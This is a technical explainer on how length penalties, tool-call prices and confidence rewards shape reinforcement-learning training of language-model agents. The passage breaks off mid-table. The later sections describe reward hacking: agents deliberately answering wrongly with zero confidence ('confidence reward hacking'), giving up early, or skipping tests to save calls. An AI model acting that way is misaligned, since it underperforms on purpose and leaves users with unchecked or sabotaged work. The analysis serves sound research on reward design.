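# Length penalties and confidence rewards in training language-model agents: how they trade task success against the cost of tool calls

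## How an agent's reward is built from success, confidence and cost

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a file editor. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt with a single number, the reward, and training adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Some developers add a term that depends on how confident the agent says it is, and some subtract a penalty for long attempts or many tool calls. Each of these changes affects which behaviour gets the highest reward, sometimes in ways the developer did not intend.

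### One attempt at one task

Suppose a user asks in which year the architect of the Sydney Opera House won the Pritzker Prize. The agent first writes that it needs the architect's name and then the year. It calls the search tool to look up the building. The software around the model runs the search and appends the results to the text so far. The model then processes the whole text again and picks out the name Jørn Utzon. A second search, for Utzon and the prize, returns a page with the year 2003. The agent answers "2003" and states a confidence of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that the answer is right.

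The full record of such an attempt is a trajectory, or rollout. Each query of the model is a turn, so this trajectory has three turns and two tool calls. Commercial agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that OpenAI's coding agent repeats it until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to ReAct, a prompting method that alternates thoughts, actions and observations. Developers first got models to behave this way by prompting alone, then by training them on example transcripts, and since about 2024 increasingly by reinforcement learning.

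The agent writes its confidence as ordinary text, like its answer. For example, in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) instruct their search agents to write a number from 0 to 100 between two tags, and a program extracts the number.

### From the trajectory to one number

A general form for the reward is

R = S + λ × (confidence term) − μn

Here S is the success term, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The agent makes n tool calls and loses μ in reward for each additional call. The weight λ sets how much the confidence term counts, and that term depends on S and the stated confidence, q.

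A common choice for the confidence term is the Brier score, the squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, (q − S)². An agent that says 0.8 and is right has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it says 0.8 and is wrong, the score is 0.64. Lower is better, so the score enters the reward with a minus sign:

R = S − λ(q − S)² − μn

With λ = 1 and μ = 0.05, the Opera House trajectory earns 1 − 0.04 − 0.10 = 0.86. If the agent had answered "2002" with the same confidence and the same two searches, it would have earned 0 − 0.64 − 0.10 = −0.74.

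One more symbol matters, although it appears nowhere in the formula: p, the agent's true chance of being right. A single trajectory is either right or wrong, and nobody can read p off it. But training acts on many attempts, and over many attempts S averages out to p. So the question of which behaviour a reward favours is always a question about the average reward at a given p. (With no confidence term, for example, an extra call pays only if it raises p by more than μ.)

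Published rewards are variations on this form. *Train Long, Think Short* (2025) uses a weighted sum of correctness, length and formatting, where length is measured in reasoning tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes out its thinking. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies success, or partial credit for evidence found, by an efficiency factor, because a subtracted penalty can rank a failure above a success. In the form above, with μ = 0.05 and no confidence term, a right answer after 21 calls earns −0.05, while an agent that gives up at once earns 0. *FrogNano* (2026), on training a small coding agent, avoids this incentive to give up early by applying its length penalty only to trajectories that succeed.

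### What training does with the number

A reward of 0.66 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the training algorithm needs a standard of comparison for each task. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to provide that standard. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, needs no second model. It samples a group of trajectories on the same task and uses their average reward as the standard. Many of the experiments on agents use GRPO or a close variant.

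Say the agent attempts the Opera House question four times, with λ = 1 and μ = 0.05 as before.

| Trajectory | Answer | q | n | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 0.8 | 2 | 0.86 | +0.70 | +1.09 |
| B | right | 0.8 | 6 | 0.66 | +0.50 | +0.78 |
| C | wrong | 0.8 | 2 | −0.74 | −0.90 | −1.41 |
| D | wrong | 0.2 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.30 | −0.47 |

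The average reward is 0.16. Subtracting it from each reward gives the column "Reward minus average". Dividing that column by 0.64, the standard deviation of the four rewards, gives the advantage in the last column. Training then makes the text of A and B more likely and the text of C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

Under a success-only reward, the same four attempts would have advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. B would not be penalized for its four extra searches, and C's confident error would be penalized as much as D's hesitant one. The confidence and cost terms are meant to distinguish A from B and C from D.

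GRPO applies one advantage to the whole trajectory, so every step gets the same credit whatever it contributed to the outcome, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. B's useless searches therefore become more likely too, because B's reward was above average. The penalty discourages them only indirectly, by giving A a larger advantage.

The other property appears when every attempt in a group succeeds. With a success-only reward, all the rewards are then equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to fix this weakness. Adding a penalty μ for each call makes the rewards differ slightly, but dividing by their spread magnifies the difference. If four attempts are all correct with equal confidence and use 2, 2, 2 and 3 calls, the attempt with the extra call gets an advantage of −1.73. That is a heavier penalty than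 C received for being confidently wrong, and making μ smaller does not reduce it, because μ cancels in the division.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the coding model behind the company's programming tool, explains that Cursor left out the division because it gives far too much weight to small differences in behaviour when all attempts are equally correct. *FrogNano* instead discards groups whose attempts all succeed or all fail before applying the length penalty, so the penalty affects only groups with both successes and failures.

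### Why developers charge for calls

If the reward counts only success, an agent loses nothing by searching once more and may gain something. Ye and colleagues call this extra exploration rational under such a reward, and they looked for it in 221 trajectories from two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a benchmark of long tool-use tasks. They found that in 82.8% of the trajectories, the agent could have dropped at least one call or merged it with a neighbouring one. Of all calls, 68.0% could have been dropped or merged without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer. The rate was similar for the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter models, which they take as a sign that the redundancy comes more from the training objective than from any one model's competence.

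Results from two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that diagnosis. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It reports that redundant calls increase during reinforcement learning. Some of these calls are searches for facts the model already knows (a large model may well know when Utzon won the prize), which researchers call cognitive offloading. Besides wasting tool calls, it can lower accuracy, because a misleading search result can override correct reasoning.

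A tool call also adds computation at every later turn, because the tool's output stays in the context, the text that the model processes each turn. Suppose the initial prompt has 1,000 tokens and each search adds 2,000. In trajectory A, which has two searches, the model processes 1,000, then 3,000, then 5,000 tokens, for a total of 9,000. In trajectory B, which has six, the total is 49,000, more than five times as many tokens for three times as many searches.

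Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the part of the text that hasn't changed. With caching, Bolin writes, the cost of running the model grows linearly with the length of the conversation rather than quadratically, though the amount of data sent still grows quadratically in Codex. The context window also sets a hard limit on how much text a model can process at once. An agent that makes hundreds of calls can fill it, and Codex then replaces the history with a shorter version.

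### Tokens, turns, calls, money, time

A length penalty can count tool calls, turns or tokens, and a run that is short by one measure can be long by another. In *Beyond Task Success*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran 27 already trained models on 191 tasks and counted all three separately. On a task that involved auditing 32 receipts, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol combined the receipts into four sheets and finished with 14 calls in 12 turns. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra read the receipts one by one but sent the 32 requests in two batches, and finished with 50 calls in 9 turns. Both got the right answer, but a penalty on calls would strongly favor Sol's run, while a penalty on turns would favor Terra's.

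Across all the models, the number of turns predicted token use better than the number of calls did. This fits the compounding described above, since each turn means another pass over the context. On routine tasks, Terra averaged more calls than Sol (18.6 against 14.9) but used fewer tokens (224,000 against 282,000). A penalty on calls may therefore be the wrong choice for a developer who wants to save computation.

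A token penalty also has to specify which tokens it counts. The penalty in *FrogNano* covers everything the model writes, including its reasoning and the text of its tool calls, but not what the tools send back. Cursor's penalty uses a weighted mix of thinking, tool-call, tool-output and final-message tokens, plus the number of calls and turns. Token and call counts don't directly measure money or time. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses an agent's cost as a price per generated token plus separate charges for tools, memory and retries. The number of calls, n, doesn't reflect how long each call takes, since opening a file and running an hour of software tests each add 1.

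*Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently* defines tool productivity as correct answers divided by total tool calls. Together, the four trajectories in the table score 2/12, or about 0.17. An agent can raise this ratio by answering more questions correctly or by making fewer calls, so the ratio means little without the success rate.

### Why developers score confidence

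A success-only reward also encourages guessing. A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 more on average than admitting ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Beyond Binary Rewards* for models that reason without tools. They propose the reward S − (q − S)², which is the formula above with λ = 1 and no penalty for tool calls. A right answer then earns 1 − (q − 1)² and a wrong one earns −q², so a wrong answer earns −0.81 at q = 0.9 and 0 at q = 0.

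Tools can make overconfidence worse. Xuan and colleagues measured a 3-billion-parameter model's average stated confidence on questions it got wrong. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, this confidence rose from 0.859 without tools to 0.967 after success-based training with a search tool. With a code interpreter, it fell from 0.971 to 0.890 on one set of mathematics problems. They attribute the difference to the tools' feedback, since a program's output exposes errors more plainly than search results do.

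The confidence term should improve calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success rate. An agent that states 0.8 confidence on each of ten questions is calibrated on those ten if it gets eight right, and overconfident by 0.3 if it gets five right. Expected calibration error, the usual summary measure, groups answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

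Calibration alone is a low bar. An agent that succeeds on half its tasks and says 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. Its average Brier score is 0.25. An agent that says 0.9 on the half where it has a 90% chance and 0.1 on the half where it has a 10% chance is equally calibrated, but scores 0.09. The Brier score thus rewards telling right from wrong as well as calibration. (It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when q equals p.)

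An overconfident agent can improve its Brier score by lowering its confidence across the board, without learning to tell its good answers from its bad ones. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training with confidence rewards lowered an agent's mean confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, where only 5.7% of steps succeeded. Much of the improvement in the Brier score came from learning that success was rare. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, rose by a modest 0.05 to 0.10, which suggests that the agent also got somewhat better at telling the two apart.

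### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about these rewards rest on very different kinds of evidence, and some are derived mathematically. Damani and colleagues prove that their reward is highest, on average, when the agent gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that it is right. The proof establishes what an ideal learner would do under the formula, but not whether GRPO, with a finite model and a few thousand tasks, would learn to do the same.

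Xuan and colleagues train the same models on the same questions under different rewards, so they can attribute differences in the results to the reward, at least for models of 3 to 7 billion parameters that answer factual questions. Applying the result to a coding agent a hundred times larger requires an extra assumption. So does applying a result on reasoning tokens to tool calls, because a tool call brings in outside information, unlike a longer chain of reasoning.

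Company reports cover the large models. Cursor built Composer 2 on a model with about a trillion parameters and reports that length penalties led the model to work more efficiently, for example by making several tool calls in parallel. This is good evidence that a developer chose to use length penalties at full scale, but it is weaker evidence of their effect than a matched pair of training runs with and without them would be.

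Outsiders can use audits of finished agents, like the one by Liu and colleagues, to compare many models under the same conditions, but they can learn little from them about why the models differ. GPT-6 Astra used about four fewer tool calls on average than GPT-6.1 Terra on the 158 tasks that both solved. A length penalty, different training data or greater skill could produce that gap.

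## Theory: when a price on tool calls makes it pay to stop

Without the confidence term, the reward is R = S − μn. An agent that always answers after n calls succeeds with probability p(n), so its average reward is p(n) − μn. One more call adds p(n + 1) − p(n) to that average and subtracts μ, so it raises the average only if it increases the chance of success by more than μ.

With a penalty of μ per tool call, the reward for a right answer offsets 20 calls at μ = 0.05 and four at μ = 0.25.

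### An easy task at three prices

Suppose an agent can answer a question from memory 40% of the time. One search raises its chance of success to 60%, and a second, third and fourth raise it to 72%, 78% and 80%.

| Calls | Chance of success | Gain from the last call | Average reward, μ = 0.05 | Average reward, μ = 0.10 | Average reward, μ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | – | 0.40 | 0.40 | **0.40** |
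| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.62 | **0.52** | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.06 | **0.63** | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

At a price of 0.05 per call, the agent does best with three calls, because a fourth would add only 0.02 to its chance of success. At 0.10, it does best with two. At 0.25, even the first search adds less to the chance of success than its price, so the agent does best to answer from memory. Compared with making all four calls, stopping at three lowers the success rate by two percentage points, and answering from memory halves it.

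Whether that last outcome is a mistake depends on how μ was chosen. If a search really costs a quarter of what a right answer is worth, the agent should answer from memory. But if the developer picked 0.25 just to discourage wasteful searches, the agent has learned to skip searches the developer wanted it to make.

A real agent also sees each result before it decides on the next call. If the first search turns up a reliable page, the chance of success may jump to 0.95, and no second search can add more than 0.05. If the first search turns up nothing, a second one may add 0.20. The same rule applies, but to the agent's chance of success given what it has found so far, so the best policy stops early in some trajectories and late in others.

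The differences in expected reward near the optimum are also small. At μ = 0.05, making three calls instead of two adds only 0.01. Individual rewards vary so much that a learner would need about 3,700 attempts at each number of calls to reduce the random error in the comparison to that size. Training could therefore easily settle on two calls instead of three.

### Calls that pay only together

The one-call comparison works when each call adds less than the one before, but it can fail when a call helps only if another follows. Suppose an agent needs one call to find a document's identifier and another to open the document. Its chance of success is 0.10 with no calls, still 0.10 after one, and 0.60 after two. At μ = 0.10, the average rewards are 0.10, 0.00 and 0.40. Two calls are best, but an agent that looked only one call ahead would never start, because one call is worse than none. In general,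 further calls raise the average reward if, for some number of them, the average gain in the chance of success per call exceeds μ. Here the gain is 0.50 over two calls, or 0.25 per call.

Training can get stuck at the same place, because it changes behaviour in small steps. Say the agent makes a first call in a share *a* of its attempts, and follows it with a second call in a share *b* of those. Its average reward is

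0.10 + a(0.40b − 0.10)

While b is below 1/4, the bracket is negative and training makes first calls rarer. Training also makes second calls more common, but only through attempts that include a first call, which are becoming less frequent. The few two-call successes might still reverse this decline if samples were unlimited, but with 8 or 16 attempts per task they may stop appearing. The agent then settles on making no calls, even though two would earn four times as much.

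### Charging only the successes

A developer can instead charge for calls only when the agent succeeds:

R = S(1 − μn)

A failure then earns 0 whatever its length. The average reward after n calls is p(n) × (1 − μn), so the expected penalty falls from μn to μn × p(n), a large reduction for an agent that rarely succeeds. On a hard task, for example, the chance of success might be 0.02 from memory and 0.04, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.25 after one, two, three and four calls, with μ = 0.10.

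| Calls | Chance of success | Average reward, always charged | Average reward, charged only on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | **0.02** | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.15 | **0.150** |

Under the always-charged penalty, the agent does best to give up at once, since four calls raise its chance of success by 0.23 but incur a penalty of 0.40. Under the success-only penalty, four calls are best. The choice of penalty matters much less on the easy task. Three calls are best under both penalties at μ = 0.05, and two at μ = 0.10. The best number of calls differs only at μ = 0.25, where it is still one under the success-only penalty.

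Lowering the penalty that applies whether or not the task succeeds to 0.05 per call makes four calls optimal on the hard task again, with an average reward of 0.05 against 0.02 for giving up. But the average rewards for one, two and three calls are −0.01, −0.02 and 0.00, so for an agent that starts out making few calls, reward falls before it rises. Penalizing calls only when the task succeeds makes such drops smaller. In the document example, the share of first calls that the agent must follow up falls from 1/4 to about 1/39 under this success-only penalty.

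Researchers have used both kinds of penalty to shorten models' written reasoning. O1-Pruner penalizes every answer. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not All Tokens Matter* that this often hurts performance, because some answers have no unnecessary words to cut. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APR*, penalize only correct answers, and only for the tokens a model writes after first reaching its final answer.

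Penalizing tool calls only in successful runs gives an agent no incentive to stop early on an impossible task, because a hundred useless searches earn the same reward as none. This matters because long runs often fail. Ye and colleagues let their agents make at most 20 calls, and almost all of the untrained model's trajectories that reached the limit ended in a wrong answer. The formula also gives a right answer a lower reward than a failure when n exceeds 1/μ.

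To get around the second problem, Chang and colleagues chose a coefficient low enough to keep the reward of a typical correct answer positive at the start of training. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a correct answer 1 + α/√length, with length in tokens, and a wrong answer 0, so a correct answer always earns more than 1. Each extra token reduces the reward less as the answer gets longer. With α = 4, going from 300 to 600 tokens lowers the reward by about 0.07, while going from 7,000 to 10,000 lowers it by less than 0.01. Ling and colleagues intend this because they assume that long answers are a sign of hard problems.

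Ye and colleagues deal with both problems at once, and they penalize tool calls rather than tokens. Their efficiency factor is between 0.5 and 1.5, so the reward for a success can't fall below zero. The factor also applies to partial credit, so wasted calls lower the reward for failed trajectories too. They cap that partial credit at less than a third of the credit for a success, which keeps every failure below every success. The penalty for a call depends on the task's estimated budget. Near that budget, one more call lowers the reward for a success by about 0.17 if the budget is three calls and about 0.05 if it is ten.

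### What GRPO does to the price

The analysis so far concerns the average reward, but GRPO trains on advantages, and dividing by the spread of rewards in the group can cancel the effect of the developer's choice of μ. This can happen, for example, when all four trajectories in a group succeed, with one, two, three and four calls.

| Calls | Reward, μ = 0.001 | Reward, μ = 0.1 | GRPO advantage at either price | Without the division, μ = 0.001 | Without the division, μ = 0.1 |
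|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.9 | +1.34 | +0.0015 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.8 | +0.45 | +0.0005 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.7 | −0.45 | −0.0005 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.6 | −1.34 | −0.0015 | −0.15 |

The distances from the average are 1.5μ, 0.5μ, −0.5μ and −1.5μ, and the spread is 1.118μ. Dividing the distances by the spread cancels the price, so cutting it by a factor of 100 changes nothing in this group. Charging only successes doesn't help either, because the two penalties are identical when every trajectory succeeds. Chang and colleagues derive the same cancellation for reasoning tokens. They note that implementations add a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, so the price matters again once it is small enough for that constant to dominate.

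*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small penalty on tool calls has almost no effect in groups that mix successes and failures. The spread of rewards in these groups comes mostly from the difference between right and wrong answers. It is about 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, so at μ = 0.001 an extra call lowers the advantage by only about 0.002. In the all-success group above, an extra call lowers it by 0.89, roughly 450 times as much. Yan and colleagues conclude that a mild penalty cannot curb tool overuse and an aggressive one suppresses calls the agent needs. Their conclusion about mild penalties holds only for mixed groups, because even the mildest penalty acts at full strength in uniform groups.

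The agent's success rate determines which kind of group is most common. With eight attempts per task and a success rate of 50%, fewer than one group in 200 consists entirely of successes. At 95%, two thirds do. A fixed μ therefore has more effect as the agent improves, but its size still matters as long as some groups are mixed. When Chang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO at two penalty weights, the lower weight gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

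Nearly uniform groups have a milder version of the problem. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that when, say, 15 of 16 answers are correct, a correct answer of above-average length can get a negative advantage. Suppose 15 of 16 trajectories succeed, with an average of four tool calls, and each success earns 1 minus 0.05 per call, while a failure earns 0. The group's average reward is 0.75. A success after six calls earns 0.70, so training makes it less likely. If only half the group had succeeded, again with an average of four calls, the average reward would be 0.40 and training would reinforce the same trajectory. The paper proposes a penalty weak enough that a correct answer of average length keeps a non-negative advantage, though the advantage can still be negative when every answer is correct.

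### When the whole group fails

With a success-only reward, the agent learns nothing from a group of trajectories that all fail or all succeed. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves more generally that, for rewards of 0 and 1, the size of GRPO's update on a task is proportional to the spread of the group's rewards. A penalty on every tool call, even in failed trajectories, makes the rewards in such a group differ whenever the call counts do. If four trajectories fail after one, two, three and four calls, their rewards are −μ, −2μ, −3μ and −4μ, and their advantages are again +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training then reinforces the quickest failure as strongly as it would reinforce the quickest success in a group where all succeed.

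Such groups are common on hard tasks. An agent that makes two calls on the hard task above succeeds 8% of the time, so about half of its groups of eight contain no success. In those groups it learns only to fail with fewer calls, which lowers its success rate and produces still more groups without a success. Developers have seen agents stop calling tools altogether during training, and this loop is one plausible explanation.

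*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) analyses the loop for reasoning tokens and shows that it disappears if wrong answers carry no length penalty. The paper also describes a slower pressure in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, where a length penalty applied to every answer still favours the shorter of two wrong ones.

Dividing by the spread caps an advantage at √(G − 1) for a group of G attempts, or about 3.9 for the groups of 16 that they use. They are therefore wrong to write that the advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a failed group become more alike. The harm comes from the advantages not shrinking. In their two-answer example, the advantage has a size of exactly 1 whether the answers differ by one token or a thousand.

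### Removing the division, or working around it

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average and skip the division. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, does this, and so did Cursor for Composer 2. The advantages then scale with μ, as the last two columns of the table show. The average update also points towards a higher average reward, so the stopping rule describes the behaviour that training favours. But the incentive doesn't change. On the hard task at μ = 0.10, giving up is still optimal under an always-charged penalty, and the quickest of four failures still gets a positive advantage, though it falls from 1.34 to 0.15.

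Removing the division seems to have little effect on accuracy. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares variants of GRPO on school mathematics problems, using a model of about a billion parameters. The variant without the division scored 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, against 0.526 for the standard version, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The comparison used a small model, with no tools and no price on calls, so it supports only the claim that the division can be dropped for ordinary success rewards.

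Another option is to divide by the spread of the whole batch, which puts all tasks on one scale. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) examines this for models that recommend products, where the reward is the fraction of 40 people who named an item. Dividing by each group's spread instead can give one person's vote the same weight as a unanimous choice. In one run with a 3-billion-parameter model, training with this per-group division broke down after about 850 steps. But a 2-billion-parameter model with an added length control trained well and benefited from the per-group division, so the breakdown is a worst case.

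Developers can also discard uniform groups, as *FrogNano* does. Chang and colleagues do so by switching to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that trains only on groups with both right and wrong answers. DAPO shortened answers as much in 50 steps as GRPO did in 600. They attribute the speed to DAPO's additional penalty on overlong answers, so the comparison is little evidence of what discarding groups does. A drawback of discarding them is that once an agent almost always succeeds on a task, it gets hardly any training on how to do the task with fewer calls.

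Yan and colleagues keep those groups and compute two separate advantages. The first compares success across the whole group. The second compares call counts among the successful trajectories only, so failures are never rewarded for making fewer calls, and it is zero if fewer than two succeed. Each advantage has its own weight, applied after the division by spread, so the developer still controls how much efficiency counts. But because the second advantage is divided by the spread in call counts, a difference of one call can count as much as a difference of ten.

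Leaving failures out of the comparison removes a further distortion, whose direction depends on whether the developer writes efficiency as a deduction or a bonus. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows that when a token penalty applies only to successes, the zeros from failures lower the length against which GRPO judges correct answers. If half the answers are correct, that length is half the correct answers' average, so GRPO treats a correct answer of average length as too long. Yan and colleagues describe the opposite effect for a reward that adds a bonus for few calls. Failures get a bonus of 0, which makes every success look efficient by comparison.

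### Charges that leave the best policy alone

Long before language-model agents, researchers asked which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer, potential-based shaping. The developer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, such as a measure of how close the agent is to its goal. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward, which the lecture notes *Inverse RL* write as

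F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. If the agent's rewards are added without discounting, γ is 1, and the potentials of the intermediate states cancel in the sum. This leaves the potential of the last state minus that of the first. Every attempt at a task starts in the same state, and the potential at the end is fixed at zero, so the potentials add the same amount to every attempt's total reward and don't change how the attempts rank.

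A call price fails this test because the agent never gets it back, whereas any charge that satisfies the theorem is returned by the time the agent answers. For example, if Φ were −μ times the number of calls so far, each call would reduce the reward by μ, as intended. But when the agent answered, the potential would return to zero, which would add back the full μn deducted for its n calls.

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may make an inferior policy optimal. They trace some well-known failures of reward design to this. In one, a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving towards a goal learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Some prices are still harmless on some tasks. At μ = 0.01, for example, the agent on the easy task still does best by making all four calls.

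Developers who put a price on calls want to change what the agent does, so failing the test is not in itself an objection. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee that a price will remove only useless calls. The safest use of a price is to break ties between policies that succeed equally often. Any positive μ favours the policy that makes fewer calls, and a small enough μ sacrifices no success. However, GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so in groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, a small μ has as much effect as a large one.

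### The nearest exit

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, uses a standard example to show how the best policy changes as the penalty per step grows. An agent moves on a grid four squares wide and three high, where one exit is worth +1 and another, just below it, is worth −1. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. Every step subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whatever the outcome, as every call subtracts μ in R = S − μn.

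| Cost per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Above 0 but below 0.0221 | Take no risks, even if that means walking into a wall many times |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round to the +1 exit from the square where a shortcut begins |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortcut past the −1 exit and risk slipping into it |
| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is worth −1 |

Intermediate costs have other optimal policies. At the highest cost, the agent leaves by the bad exit when that exit is closer, because the good exit is worth only 2 points more and a two-step detour costs more than 3. For a language-model agent, the nearest exit corresponds to answering immediately, whether or not the answer is right.

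The step cost at which the risky shortcut becomes worthwhile, 0.0850, is a small fraction of the prize and far below the step cost at which the agent gives up. Similarly, a tool-using agent under a moderate price could keep making the calls it needs to produce an answer but drop the ones that check it. A coding agent might still open the right files and write the fix, but submit it without running the tests.

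## Theory: which confidence rewards make honesty pay

A confidence term can distort two decisions: what number the agent states, and whether it tries to be right at all. Without a price on tool calls, the reward depends only on the stated confidence q and on whether the answer is right. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. An agent whose true chance of being right is p then earns, on average,

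p × f(q) + (1 − p) × g(q)

A good design makes the honest report, q = p, the best one at every p. It also makes the average reward rise with p, so that the agent gains by improving its chances. Some natural-looking designs encourage dishonest reports, and others encourage honest ones but give the agent a higher reward for failing on purpose.

### Bonuses and linear scores

The crudest design adds the agent's stated confidence, q, to its success score, S, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives R = S + q. If the agent has a probability p of being right, its average reward is p + q, so it should always claim certainty. Giving the bonus only for right answers, R = S(1 + q), has the same flaw, because the average reward is p(1 + q), which is also highest at q = 1. An agent with a 5% chance of being right averages 0.10 by claiming certainty and 0.0525 by reporting 5%. Overstating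 confidence carries no penalty because a wrong answer earns 0 at every q.

Adding q when the answer is right and subtracting q when it is wrong penalizes confident errors, but it still rewards exaggeration. The confidence term averages q(2p − 1), so the best report is 1 if p is above one half and 0 if it is below. At p = 0.6, for example, an honest report adds 0.12 on average and a claim of certainty adds 0.20. An agent trained to the optimum would report full confidence whether its chance of being right was 51% or 99%. Penalizing the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, |q − S|, has the same fault, because the average reward differs from q(2p − 1) only by a term that doesn't depend on q.

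### Why squaring the gap works

The Brier score squares the gap, and its average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the term (q − p)² depends on the report q, and it is zero when q = p. At p = 0.6, the average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.28 for reporting 0.8 and 0.40 for reporting 1. Honest reporting gives the lowest average penalty, which is why the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome, is also proper.

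Agents usually state confidence in whole percentages, and this rounding does little harm. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Brier score to a fixed list of confidence values and proves that the best report is the listed value nearest to p. An agent with a 0.667 chance of success should therefore say 67%.

However, a proper scoring rule by itself gives the agent no reason to answer correctly. If the agent honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its average Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1. An agent can therefore get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows is wrong, such as gibberish or "Unknown", and reporting zero confidence. If the Brier score is the whole reward, this scores better than an honest attempt on every question where the agent is less than certain.

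In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the term "confidence reward hacking" for when an agent deliberately answers wrongly, with low stated confidence, because that scores better than trying to answer correctly.

### Adding the success term

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward, S − (q − S)², averages

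p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is again q = p, and an honest agent earns p², so it always gains by improving its chance of being right. At p = 0.6, attempting the task and reporting honestly earns 0.36, claiming certainty earns 0.20, and failing deliberately earns 0.

But the p² curve is flat near zero. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A success-only reward adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore weakens the incentive to improve on questions the agent mostly gets wrong, which matters once the reward also penalizes each tool call.

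### Too much weight on confidence

A developer who cares a lot about calibration might give the Brier part more weight. With k for that weight (the λ of the general formula), the reward is S − k(q − S)². Honest reports remain best for any positive k, because the weight multiplies the whole squared gap. The average reward of an honest attempt becomes

p − kp(1 − p) = p(1 − k(1 − p))

A deliberately wrong answer with q = 0 earns exactly 0. The honest attempt earns less than that whenever k(1 − p) exceeds 1, that is, whenever

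p < 1 − 1/k

For k up to 1, deliberate failure is never better than an honest attempt. For larger k, the agent should attempt a question only if its chance of success is high enough: at least 50% for k = 2, 75% for k = 4 and 90% for k = 10. Each entry in the following table is the average reward for an honest attempt, so a negative entry means that deliberate failure is better.

| True chance, p | Brier score alone | k = 1/3 | k = 1 (RLCR) | k = 2 | Success plus logarithmic score |
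|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

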